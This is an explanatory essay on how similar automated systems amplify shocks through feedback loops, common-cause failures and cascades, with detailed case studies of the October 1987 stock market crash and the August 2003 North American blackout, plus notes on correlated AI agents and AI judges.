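# How Similar Automated Systems Turned Shocks into Collapses, from the 1987 Crash to AI Agents

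## How similar systems can make a shock worse

Automated systems trade shares, disconnect faulty power lines and install software on millions of computers, mostly without anyone watching each action. Many of these systems are similar because their owners bought the same product, followed the same standard or copied a successful method. The similarity makes little difference on an ordinary day, but several times since the stock market crash of 1987, the same disturbance has hit many similar systems at about the same time, and the outcome has been much worse than the disturbance alone could explain.

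The shock is the outside disturbance that starts the episode, such as bad news, a fault on a power line or a faulty file. Amplification is the further damage caused by the systems' own reactions. A small shock with a lot of amplification can look just like a large shock with none, but changing how the systems react would help only in the first case.

### Three routes to joint failure

In some episodes, the systems react to a quantity that they also change. Suppose a trader must sell once losses reach a limit. The sale lowers the price, which brings other traders to their limits, and they sell too. This is a feedback loop, in which a reaction changes the quantity it responds to and so causes more of the same reaction. Danielsson and Shin (2002) argued in *Endogenous Risk* that the greatest damage in financial markets comes from this kind of risk, which arises wherever people both react to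 their surroundings and alter them. They compared it to poker, where the outcome depends on the other players, and complained that risk managers treated markets as roulette. One of their cases was portfolio insurance, a method of selling shares as prices fall, which they held partly responsible for the 1987 crash.

Danielsson and Shin's other illustration was London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that it closed for more than 18 months. In their account, a gust moved the deck, everyone shifted stance at once to keep their balance, and the shift pushed the deck further. In the engineers' tests, adding walkers had little effect up to 156 people, but ten more made the wobble grow sharply. Part of this account has not held up. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* rejects as "wildly inaccurate" the view that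 the pedestrians fell into step. Walkers who each adjust their feet to stay upright can feed energy into the sway while keeping their own rhythm. The feedback loop can therefore occur without the unison that Danielsson and Shin assumed, as long as people's reactions push in the same direction on average.

In a common-cause failure, by contrast, many systems fail together because they share a flaw or an input, and none of them affects the others. The faulty file that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 would have crashed a vulnerable computer even if no other computer existed, whereas a single portfolio insurer would barely have moved the market.

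Engineers have worried about common causes of failure for decades because they undermine the usual safety measure of installing a spare. Suppose a pump fails to start one time in 100. Two independent pumps should both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared defect, both fail about one time in 1,000. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, reports such failures in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy, and adds that the term has no standard definition. Some engineers use it more broadly than this report does. Common-cause failures are more likely in a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, model or component.

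Overload can also spread from one system to the next. Suppose three power lines each carry 60 units and can carry at most 80. If one fails, the other two must carry 90 each, so they fail as well. Ten such lines would survive the loss of one, because the other nine would carry about 67 each. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* models cascades in networks such as power grids and gives the August 1996 failure of the western United States grid as a real example. In the model, removing a single heavily loaded station can bring down a large part of the network, while removing a lightly loaded one changes little. The line trips of August 2003 were also part of a cascade, which led to a blackout that left 55 million people in northeastern North America without power, according to *Network Overload due to Massive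 Attacks* (2018). In a cascade, spare capacity matters more than similarity between the parts. Three different lines would fail in the same order if they all ran close to their limits.

The routes often combine, as when a shared defect stops the first few machines and overload stops the rest. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate how failures spread through a large random network of AI agents, meaning systems built on a learned model that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. When each failed agent brings down fewer than one other on average, the failure stops spreading. Above one, a large outbreak becomes possible. By their formula, it reaches about 18% of the network at an average of 1.1 and about 80% at an average of 2. Dividing the network into ten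 sealed blocks cuts the reach of a failure that starts at a single point to a tenth of that, but it does not protect against a defect that every block already contains.

### Why numbers do not protect

Large groups usually dampen shocks because their members react differently. The Systemic Risk Centre in London explains that when the same news leads one trader to buy and another to sell, their actions mostly cancel the shock. When traders all react the same way, they can make the shock worse.

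Statistics has an exact version of this. Suppose there are $N$ systems, and the action of each varies around its normal level with variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how widely it swings. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between pairs of systems: 0 if the swings of one are unrelated to those of another, and 1 if all move in lockstep. The variance of their average action is then

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

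The left-hand term comes from what is private to each system and shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The right-hand term comes from what the systems have in common and does not depend on $N$. This is because a group of 100 systems has 100 individual variances but 4,950 pairs, and every pair that tends to move together adds to the total. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI traders and calls the right-hand term a floor.

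With 100 systems and $\rho = 0.3$, the private part comes to $0.007\sigma^2$ and the floor to $0.3\sigma^2$, or $0.307\sigma^2$ together. If the systems were independent the figure would be $0.01\sigma^2$. An average of $n$ independent systems has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so these hundred steady the average only as well as $1/0.307$, or about 3.3, independent ones would. The general expression for this effective number is

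$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

and it can never exceed $1/\rho$. Ten systems with the same correlation are worth 2.7 independent ones, so the next ninety add roughly half a system between them. A million would be worth 3.33.

A correlation of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors on 1,000 items had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so on contested items some of the shared errors may be shared disagreements with people rather than mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a different panel of ten AI judges was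 worth 3.51 independent ones.

More generally, an estimate of $\rho$ describes only the conditions in which it was measured. Traders who seem independent through a quiet year may all have a rule that takes effect only after a 10% fall. Danielsson and Shin make a similar complaint about risk models, which do little harm in calm markets but are misleading in the crises they are meant for. An effective number calculated from ordinary days is probably too high for a crisis.

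### Feedback and its multiplier

The variance formula takes the systems' actions as given and leaves out how those actions affect the price, voltage or queue that the systems monitor. A different quantity, $g$, measures this effect as the further movement that reactions cause for each unit of movement.

Let bad news lower a price by 1%, and let $g$ be 0.5. Automatic sales in response to that fall push the price down another 0.5%, the sales in response to the 0.5% take off another 0.25%, and so on. The steps add up to 2%. In general the total is the shock times

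$$1+g+g^2+g^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}.$$

At $g = 0.9$, the same initial 1% fall grows to 10% in total. At $g = 1$ or above, each step is at least as large as the one before, so the sum has no finite limit. Actual prices do stop falling, because sellers run out of assets to sell, bargain hunters start buying, or an exchange halts trading, none of which the formula includes.

The multiplier grows faster as $g$ rises. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.6 turns a 2% fall into 2.5%, which hardly anyone would notice, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 turns a 5% fall into 10%. As more firms adopt the same method, a market can therefore move towards the dangerous range with few visible signs until a shock arrives.

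Researchers have tried to measure something close to $g$ in real markets. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) treats trading as a chain of events in which each event can trigger others. Its key quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of events that one event directly triggers. When the ratio is below 1, chains of reactions die out. According to *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014), the ratio also equals the share of all events that the market itself generates, under steady conditions. Similarly, $g$ in the multiplier equals the share of the total change that comes from amplification. At $g = 0.9$, amplification accounts for nine of the ten percentage points and the original shock for one.

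Similarity affects $g$ because $g$ is the net result of everyone's reactions. If automatic sellers contribute 0.8 and bargain hunters, who buy when prices fall, contribute −0.5, then $g$ is 0.3 and a 1% shock causes a total fall of about 1.4%. If the bargain hunters leave the market, $g$ rises to 0.8 and the same shock causes a 5% fall, even though the sellers follow the same rules as before. Danielsson and Shin say that feedback stays small while the traders who follow a rule are small relative to the market, or while the active traders hold diverse positions.

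If nearly everyone reacts against the movement, $g$ is negative and similarity makes the shock smaller. When $g$ is −0.5, a 1% fall shrinks to about 0.7%. Ross and colleagues saw both signs of $g$ in a simulated market. AI traders with accurate information moved the price towards its true value, but the same models moved it away when they were all given the same false commentary.

Nagaraj and Lee derive the same multiplier for AI agents that each partly copy their peers' average behaviour. In their model, this copying only enlarges an existing common shock, unless agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad. In that case, the group moves together even though its members share no model, tool or data. The mathematics is sound, but they acknowledge that the premise that deference rises under stress is a conjecture, and their numbers are illustrations that they did not fit to any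 real market.

### Three questions to ask of an episode

The similarity that matters is in how the systems reacted when the shock came. Brand names are a poor guide to this, because programs from different makers can contain the same threshold, and two copies of one program can act differently on different data. Sometimes similarity had little to do with how bad a shock became, and one very large seller or a lack of spare capacity explains more.

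Similarity can also be useful. Shared standards let equipment from different manufacturers work on one grid. When a thousand machines run the same program, one correction fixes them all, whereas separately written programs would each have their own defects, and nobody would understand more than a few of them. Much similarity comes from people doing their jobs well. ESRB (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole, points out that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and all strive for best practice. The report still counts uniform AI models as a danger, because a single flaw or corrupt data update could make many institutions fail at once.

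Whether people can intervene during a fall depends on how fast the systems react. The multiplier gives the size of the final fall but not how long it takes. With $g$ at 0.9, a 1% shock needs 21 rounds of reaction to reach a fall of 9%. If a round takes a trading day, managers and regulators have about a month to notice the pattern, telephone each other and change the rules. With rounds of one second, they have only 21 seconds, so only a limit set in advance can help.

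A feedback loop can keep a system from recovering after the shock that started it has passed. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) gives the example of a retry storm. A server slows down under a burst of traffic, and programs that get no answer in time send their requests again. The repeated requests keep the queue full, so later requests also go unanswered and are sent again. In a simulation of one such server, traffic returned to its normal level after 400 seconds, but the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds later. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) stresses that every component may be working correctly in failures of this type. Engineers then have no broken part to replace and must break the loop, for example by rejecting customers' requests until the queue has drained.

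## Portfolio insurance and the stock market crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed under Nicholas Brady to investigate, put much of the blame on institutions that used portfolio insurance. These institutions sold more as prices fell, which can start a feedback loop by pushing prices lower still. Investigators have disagreed ever since about whether they sold enough to turn a bad week into a crash.

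### Copying a put option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, however low the market price falls. Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of shares and buys a put that lets it sell them for $95 million in a year's time. The fund keeps any gains, and it cannot lose more than $5 million plus the cost of the put.

Portfolio insurers offered similar protection without buying a put. They used futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A futures contract fixes a price today for a sale at a later date, so anyone who has sold one gains when the index falls. The insurer sells just enough futures to gain what the put would have gained from the next small fall. Standard option theory gives the fraction of the portfolio to cover as

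$$h=\Phi(-d_1),\qquad d_1=\frac{\ln(S/K)+(r+\sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} .$$

Here $S$ is the current value of the shares, $K$ the protected value, $T$ the time left in years, $r$ the interest rate and $\sigma$ the yearly volatility of share prices. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns $-d_1$ into a number between 0 and 1.

With an interest rate of 6%, volatility of 16% and no dividends, $h$ starts at 0.22, so the insurer sells futures on $22 million of shares. If the market immediately drops 10%, the portfolio is worth $90 million and $h$ rises to 0.45. The insurer now needs futures on about $41 million of shares, but those it has already sold cover just under $20 million, so it must sell another $21 million. A second 10% fall would require it to sell about $20 million more. If the market instead climbs back to where it began, the insurer has to buy back the futures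 it sold for $21 million at a price of about $23 million.

Selling low and buying high in this way is the cost of the protection. A former member of Brady's staff explains in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that these losses were supposed to total less than the price of a put. That assumed the insurer could always trade near the last price. One fund with $21 million to sell could reasonably expect to get close to that price, but all the insured funds would be selling at the same time.

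The Brady task force estimated that portfolio insurers managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. A typical formula required selling over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, so a fall of that size would lead to sales of at least $12 billion, compared with about $10 billion of trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) on an ordinary day. Some pension funds had also bought more shares than they otherwise would have because they thought insurance would let them sell quickly, so the strategy helped to raise prices before it contributed to their fall.

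### How index arbitrage carried the selling to New York

Portfolio insurers preferred to sell futures, which traded in Chicago, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. Several firms had no authority to trade their clients' shares. The insurers' futures selling spread to the stock market through index arbitrage, in which traders profit from price gaps between the two markets.

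Suppose the S&P 500 is at 300 and its futures should trade at 302, because interest on the price of the shares exceeds dividends by 2 points over the life of the contract. Portfolio insurers then sell futures until they drop to 297. An arbitrageur who owns the shares sells them at 300, buys futures at 297 and earns the 2 points of net interest until the contract expires. The futures price must equal the index at expiry, so the arbitrageur ends up 5 points better off than if he had kept the shares. These trades push futures up and shares down until the gap closes.

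Arbitrageurs sent their share orders through DOT, an electronic system that delivered baskets of orders to the exchange's specialists. A specialist was the dealer responsible for keeping trading in a particular share orderly, if necessary by buying when nobody else would.

### From 14 to 20 October

The shock came on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and interest rates rose. News of a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers also pushed down the shares of likely targets. The Dow fell 95 points that day, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday.

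Over those three days, insurers sold futures worth $530 million, $965 million and $2.1 billion, according to the Brady task force. Their formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could anticipate more selling. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), a Federal Reserve paper, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October warning that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". The task force found that some trading firms sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

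On Monday so many sell orders were waiting that specialists delayed trading in many shares. At 10 a.m., 95 companies that made up 30% of the S&P 500 by value had not yet traded. The published index used Friday's prices for them, which made futures look far too cheap. Arbitrageurs responded to this gap by ordering sales of shares, received much less than they expected, and rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Their buying set off a rally at about 11 a.m.

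Selling by portfolio insurers overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. they sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares during the day, each worth just under $100 million. The specialists had started the morning with at most $3 billion to buy shares, but investors sold $21 billion worth by the close.

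Order handling then broke down. Brokers put orders for 396 million shares into DOT that day, more than the printers at some trading posts could handle, and Carlson notes that the exchange reported trades more than an hour late. Arbitrageurs could no longer tell what price they would get, and after about 2 p.m. many stopped trading. This removed some sellers from the stock market, but also some of the main buyers from the futures market. Futures fell to 20 points below the index, and the gap scared off potential stock buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

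On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with money. The Dow rose nearly 200 points in the first hour, but portfolio insurers and other traders kept selling futures, which fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. At their lowest, futures prices implied a Dow of about 1,400. The NYSE had barred brokers from using DOT for arbitrage on their own account, so there was little arbitrage buying to support futures prices.

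The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures reopened just after 1 p.m., portfolio insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This is the closest the episode comes to an experiment on the effect of the insurers' selling. It does not isolate that effect, because the suspension also removed an alarming price from traders' screens and left investors without a cheap alternative to buying shares.

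Large companies ended the fall by announcing, one after another, that they would buy back their own shares. The Dow closed up 102 points. The Federal Reserve had been privately pressing banks to keep lending, because traders with losing futures positions had to hand over about ten times as much cash as usual. Carlson cites a report that Citicorp's lending to securities firms rose to $1.4 billion that day, from the usual $200–400 million.

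### Similar figures, opposite conclusions

The Brady task force concluded that a small number of portfolio insurers and mutual funds had driven the fall by selling regardless of price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, disagreed. The CFTC's preliminary report attributed 12% to 24% of S&P 500 futures volume on 19 October to portfolio insurers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash*. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988) gave a figure of 20% for hedging institutions, most of them portfolio insurers.

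Insurers sold 34,500 of the 162,000 contracts traded that day, or 21%. The task force's figure was over 40% because it left out trades by the exchange's market makers, who buy and sell all day and account for much of the volume. The two bodies agreed about how much the insurers sold but disagreed about the effect of those sales.

| Date | Change in the Dow (points) | Institutional hedgers' share of S&P 500 futures sales | Index arbitrage's share of NYSE sales |
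|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | −95 | 3% | 13% |
| 15 October | −57 | 6% | 6% |
| 16 October | −108 | 10% | 11% |
| 19 October | −508 | 20% | 6% |
| 20 October | +102 | 30% | 0.4% |

The last two columns come from the CFTC, which mainly disputed what it called the "cascade theory", in which insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs pass the selling on to shares, and lower share prices make insurers sell again. The CFTC's staff tested the first link by building an index only from shares that were actually trading. At 10 a.m. on 19 October, futures appeared 10 to 12 points underpriced against the official index but were almost in line with the staff's index. Futures had therefore not led shares down at the opening. This evidence is persuasive for the morning, but from about 1:30 p.m. the gap was large against both indexes.

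The CFTC also found that insurers did not sell most heavily in the half-hours when prices fell most, and that arbitrage had dwindled before the steepest drop. This is good evidence that arbitrage did not drive the crash, but weaker evidence that the insurers did not, because they were selling shares directly as well as selling futures. The CFTC pointed out that investors sold nearly 52 million shares in baskets unrelated to futures, well above the total for arbitrage. By its own count, insurers sold 39.9 million of those shares.

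Its third argument was that prices stayed low. A fall caused by trading methods alone should reverse once the selling stops, but the Dow ended the year at 1,940, having regained less than a quarter of its October loss. The Brady task force observed, however, that the Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, which recovered the 220 points lost in Monday's final hour. The rest of the fall may have been a correction that portfolio insurers hastened but did not cause.

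The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, took a position between the two. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile Since the Crash* reported that the SEC's staff could not say precisely what caused the fall, but that they listed a realisation that shares were overvalued among the basic factors. Ruder (1988), the SEC's chairman, told Congress that portfolio insurance and arbitrage together made up more than 40% of trading in S&P 500 shares between 1 and 2 p.m. on 19 October, and more than 60% in three ten-minute intervals. The staff also described an "overhang", in which investors were reluctant to buy because they could not tell how much the insurers still had to sell. Counts of contracts do not capture this effect, so the insurers' share of volume may understate their influence.

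Two decades later, Carlson thought that portfolio insurance may have turned the fall into a feedback loop because so many investors used it at once, but that it could not be entirely to blame, since many other institutions were selling too.

### Could so few sales move prices so far?

Portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of American shares. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely linked with portfolio insurance, defended it by questioning how sales that small could lower the price of all shares by 20%.

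Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, helped to answer this question with a model in which investors learn from prices. Some traders have private information about what shares are worth. The others know this, so they treat a falling price as a sign that someone has bad news. A portfolio insurer sells only because the price has already fallen, but other traders cannot see that this is the reason.

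Suppose buyers will absorb a block of shares once the price is $1 below what they think each share is worth. If they know the seller is a portfolio insurer, the price falls by $1. But suppose they mistakenly suspect bad news and lower their estimate by 90 cents for every dollar the price falls. Each dollar then widens the gap by only 10 cents, so the price must fall by $10 to attract the same buyers.

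Portfolio insurers sell more as the price falls. Over some range of prices, their sales can grow faster than other investors' purchases, which makes every price in that range unstable. When the price is at the top of the range, slightly bad news makes it drop to a much lower level, where there are finally enough buyers. According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, Gennotte and Leland calculated that insured holdings of 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if nobody else knew the insurers planned to sell. Their model implies that insurers can reduce this danger by announcing their sales in advance, so that buyers do not mistake the insurers for informed sellers.

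The model fits 1987 only in part. Insured assets were about 2% of the market, well below 5%. The insurers' intentions were also widely known, since newspapers had discussed them and rival firms were trading ahead of the insurers. But traders did not know how much selling was still to come or who was behind each sell order.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, tried to measure directly how much portfolio insurers' sales lowered prices. The insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares over four days. By the usual rule of thumb, selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, so these sales should have lowered prices by 0.63%. Kyle and Obizhaeva argued that the rule fails for the market as a whole, where risk changes hands so quickly that one day's trading is equivalent to many days' trading in a single share. They estimated price effects from more than 400,000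 orders in individual shares, scaled them up on this principle, and calculated that the sales would lower prices by 16.8%. The Dow fell by about 32%.

These estimates imply very different values of $g$, the further fall that reactions cause for each 1% fall. With $60 billion insured, the formulas required sales of about $1.2 billion for each 1% the market lost. By the rule of thumb, these sales lower prices by another 0.05%, which adds little to the original fall. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, they lower prices by another 1.6%, so $g$ is above 1 and each round of selling causes a larger fall than the one before. In the first week, insurers made less than a third of the required sales, which by the same estimate would put $g$ near 0.5, enough to double a shock.

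The higher estimate assumes that a sale's effect on price is proportional to its size. In Kyle and Obizhaeva's data on individual shares, a rule in which the effect grows with the square root of size fits somewhat better overall, although not for the largest orders in the most active shares. The square-root rule predicts much smaller falls in crashes. Their estimate shows only that portfolio insurers could have caused around half of the decline.

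### Falls without insurers

Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, but markets with few insurers of their own also crashed, which is the hardest evidence to explain for anyone who blames it. London was down 10% by midday on 19 October, before New York had opened, and Tokyo and London each fell by almost 15% the next day.

But foreign markets were linked to New York. Some American mutual funds sold in London that Monday to get ahead of the selling they expected at home, and Tokyo's large fall came after New York's. The falls abroad show that fear spread readily between countries, but they cannot be used to determine how far American prices would have dropped if portfolio insurers had not sold.

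The fall in New York on 26 October provides a cleaner comparison. The Dow lost 157 points, or about 8%, yet the CFTC's survey recorded no index arbitrage that day, and institutional hedgers bought almost as many futures as they sold. Ordinary investors could evidently sell heavily without following a formula. When the economist Robert Shiller surveyed market participants just after the crash, many said they had reacted more to price movements than to any particular news. Selling in response to falling prices creates its own feedback loop, which the portfolio insurers' sales would have strengthened.

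### How alike the sellers were

Portfolio insurers followed nearly the same rule, but three very large firms accounted for $2.8 billion of the $4 billion in futures that insurers sold on 19 October. Mutual funds added to the pressure because they had to pay customers who were withdrawing money. One fund group made about a quarter of all NYSE sales by value in the first half-hour. Some of what seems to be the effect of similar rules was therefore due to the size of a few sellers. If a thousand small funds had held the same assets, their formulas would have required the same sales, but probably not in blocks of $100 million.

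The insurers' trading also differed more than their formulas did. One fund manager told the CFTC's staff that he had sold futures until he reached the exchange's limit for his firm. Another stopped at around noon on Monday, 19 October, because futures looked too cheap, although the program was still recommending sales. A third completed most of its sales on Monday and bought some of the futures back on Tuesday. The Brady task force estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion during the crash and that insurers carried out roughly half to two-thirds of that.

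Portfolio insurers could hold back because they ran their models only from time to time and traded in batches, so a manager had time to review a recommendation and refuse it. The Brady task force wanted safeguards that did not depend on such refusals. It recommended a single agency to oversee matters affecting both stocks and futures, unified clearing of trades, consistent collateral rules across the two markets, and coordinated trading pauses. Exchanges began to adopt the pauses in 1988.

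## Relay trips and a silent alarm in the blackout of August 2003

Fund managers in 1987 could decline to follow a program's recommendation, but the protective relays on a power grid disconnect lines and generators within seconds, without human approval. On Thursday 14 August 2003, relays helped to turn the loss of a few lines in Ohio into a blackout across parts of eight American states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) gives the same number of people but more than 70,000 MW. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Council, wrote the industry's reliability standards, which were voluntary at the time.

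### Frequency, voltage and line loading

Grids can store very little electricity, so generators must produce it at the instant customers use it. North American generators turn in step at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and it rises when customers use less. The grid that covers the eastern two-thirds of the United States and Canada is so large that losing 1,000 MW of generation lowers its frequency by only about 0.03 Hz.

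Frequency is normally almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies from place to place. Voltage drops where customers draw a lot of power and nearby generators cannot maintain it. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so at low voltage a line must carry more current to deliver the same power.

Current heats a line, and the hot metal expands and sags towards the ground. Each line therefore has a rating that limits how much it should carry. Power divides among all available paths, with more of it taking those with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current), so operators cannot simply choose which line it takes. When one line goes out of service, its load moves to the others immediately. NERC's standards required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line or generator.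 After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another.

### How heavy load can look like a fault

When a line touches a tree, current rushes to the ground and the voltage drops. A relay detects this short circuit, or fault, and opens circuit breakers at the end of the line. Engineers call this tripping the line.

The most common relay on large lines divides voltage by current. During a fault, the result is roughly the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault, which shows how far away the fault is. The relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers the first 80% of the line and acts at once. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well into the lines beyond and waits one or two seconds, so it acts only if the equipment closer to the fault has failed to act.

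Suppose a line has an impedance of 40 ohms and its zone 3 trip setting is 100 ohms, so the relay trips the line if the ratio stays below 100. On an ordinary day the relay measures 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, a ratio of 200 ohms. Then other lines fail and the current rises to 1,700 amperes. The ratio drops to 118 ohms, which is still safe. If the voltage now falls by 10% while customers draw the same power, the current must rise to about 1,890 amperes. The ratio becomes 180,000 divided by 1,890, or 95 ohms, and the relay trips the line. There is no fault, and the line was delivering no more power than a moment earlier. (Real relays also take into account the timing of the current relative to the voltage, which this example ignores.)

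### Two hours in which people could have acted

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw the reliability of several utilities' networks, including FirstEnergy's in northern Ohio. MISO used a program called a state estimator to combine measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, and a second program to predict what would happen if a line failed. Shortly after noon on 14 August, the state estimator gave a poor result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off the setting that ran it automatically every five minutes, corrected the error by about 1 p.m. and went to lunch without turning the setting back on.

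MISO noticed the problem at about 2:40 p.m., but by then the program had the wrong status for another line, which had hit a tree in southern Ohio at 2:02 p.m. MISO had no working predictions until 3:41 p.m.

At 1:31 p.m. FirstEnergy lost Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland that helped support the voltage, and then had to import more power over its lines. Soon after 2:14 p.m. the company's alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event, and the program issued no more alarms. Nothing warned the operators that the program had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

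The server running the alarm program failed at 2:41 p.m., and a backup took over. The program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, in which the same fault disabled both servers, so the backup was useless. Automatic messages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08 p.m. but did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked. The alarms were still not working after the restart.

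Most of FirstEnergy's monitoring system still worked, and it kept sending accurate data to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. AEP called at 2:32 p.m. to say that a shared line, Star–South Canton, had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and dismissed the report. Others called with similar reports over the next hour, but the operators rarely shared them with one another. At 3:42 p.m. an operator finally told the computer staff that something seemed seriously wrong.

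By then three of the region's main lines, which run at 345 kilovolts, had failed.

| Time (p.m.) | Line | Load as a share of its rating | Reason for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree |
| 3:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree |
| 3:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree |
| 4:05:55 | Dale–West Canton | 160–180% | Sagged into a tree |
| 4:05:57 | Sammis–Star | over 120% | Zone 3 relay |

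The first three lines to fail were all within their emergency ratings. The Task Force blamed overgrown trees rather than excessive sagging of the lines, and found that FirstEnergy's five-year trimming cycle was normal for the industry. The losses were partly a common-cause failure, since the same neglect had left all three lines exposed on the same hot, still afternoon, but they also started a cascade. In the investigators' simulation, the loss of Hanna–Juniper raised the load on Star–South Canton from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, still below its emergency rating.

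The loss of the three lines pushed power onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron, which began to fail at 3:39 p.m. Sixteen of them eventually failed, cutting off customers who were using about 600 MW. The most heavily loaded line, Dale–West Canton, lasted more than 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree.

AEP had asked a neighbouring grid operator at 3:35 p.m. to cancel 350 MW of power transfers to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and later analysis showed that this one would hardly have helped. The line was mostly supplying local demand, so the remedy was to cut off some customers deliberately, which engineers call load shedding. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand, before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. Elsewhere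 in its report, the Task Force was less confident, writing that 3:46 p.m. may already have been too late.

FirstEnergy did not shed any load before Sammis–Star tripped. It had no automatic scheme that responded to low voltage, its operators had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator, and they could disconnect few customers remotely. The 30-minute rule would have allowed too much time, because Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin.

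### Seven minutes in which they could not

The trip of Sammis–Star at 4:05:57 p.m. cut the 345-kilovolt route from southeastern Ohio to the north of the state. For the next three minutes, the grid stabilized after each further loss. Then two more lines from the south tripped, at 4:08:59 and 4:09:06 p.m. A zone 3 relay tripped the second when voltage had fallen to 80% of normal. Outside power could now reach Cleveland and Toledo only through Michigan or from Pennsylvania along the southern shore of Lake Erie, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's network jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW.

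Between 4:10:36 and 4:10:39 p.m., relays cut the main lines across Michigan and the last large line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania. This left Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit with only one major route to outside power, through Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW as power looped through Pennsylvania and New York. About a second later, 2,100 MW was flowing from Michigan into Ontario.

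Relays along the route responded to these swings as if they were faults, and by 4:10:45 p.m. they had separated most of Ontario, New York and New England from the rest of the eastern grid. The separated area generated too little power for its customers and soon broke into smaller islands, areas with no working connection to their neighbours. By 4:13 p.m. at least 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

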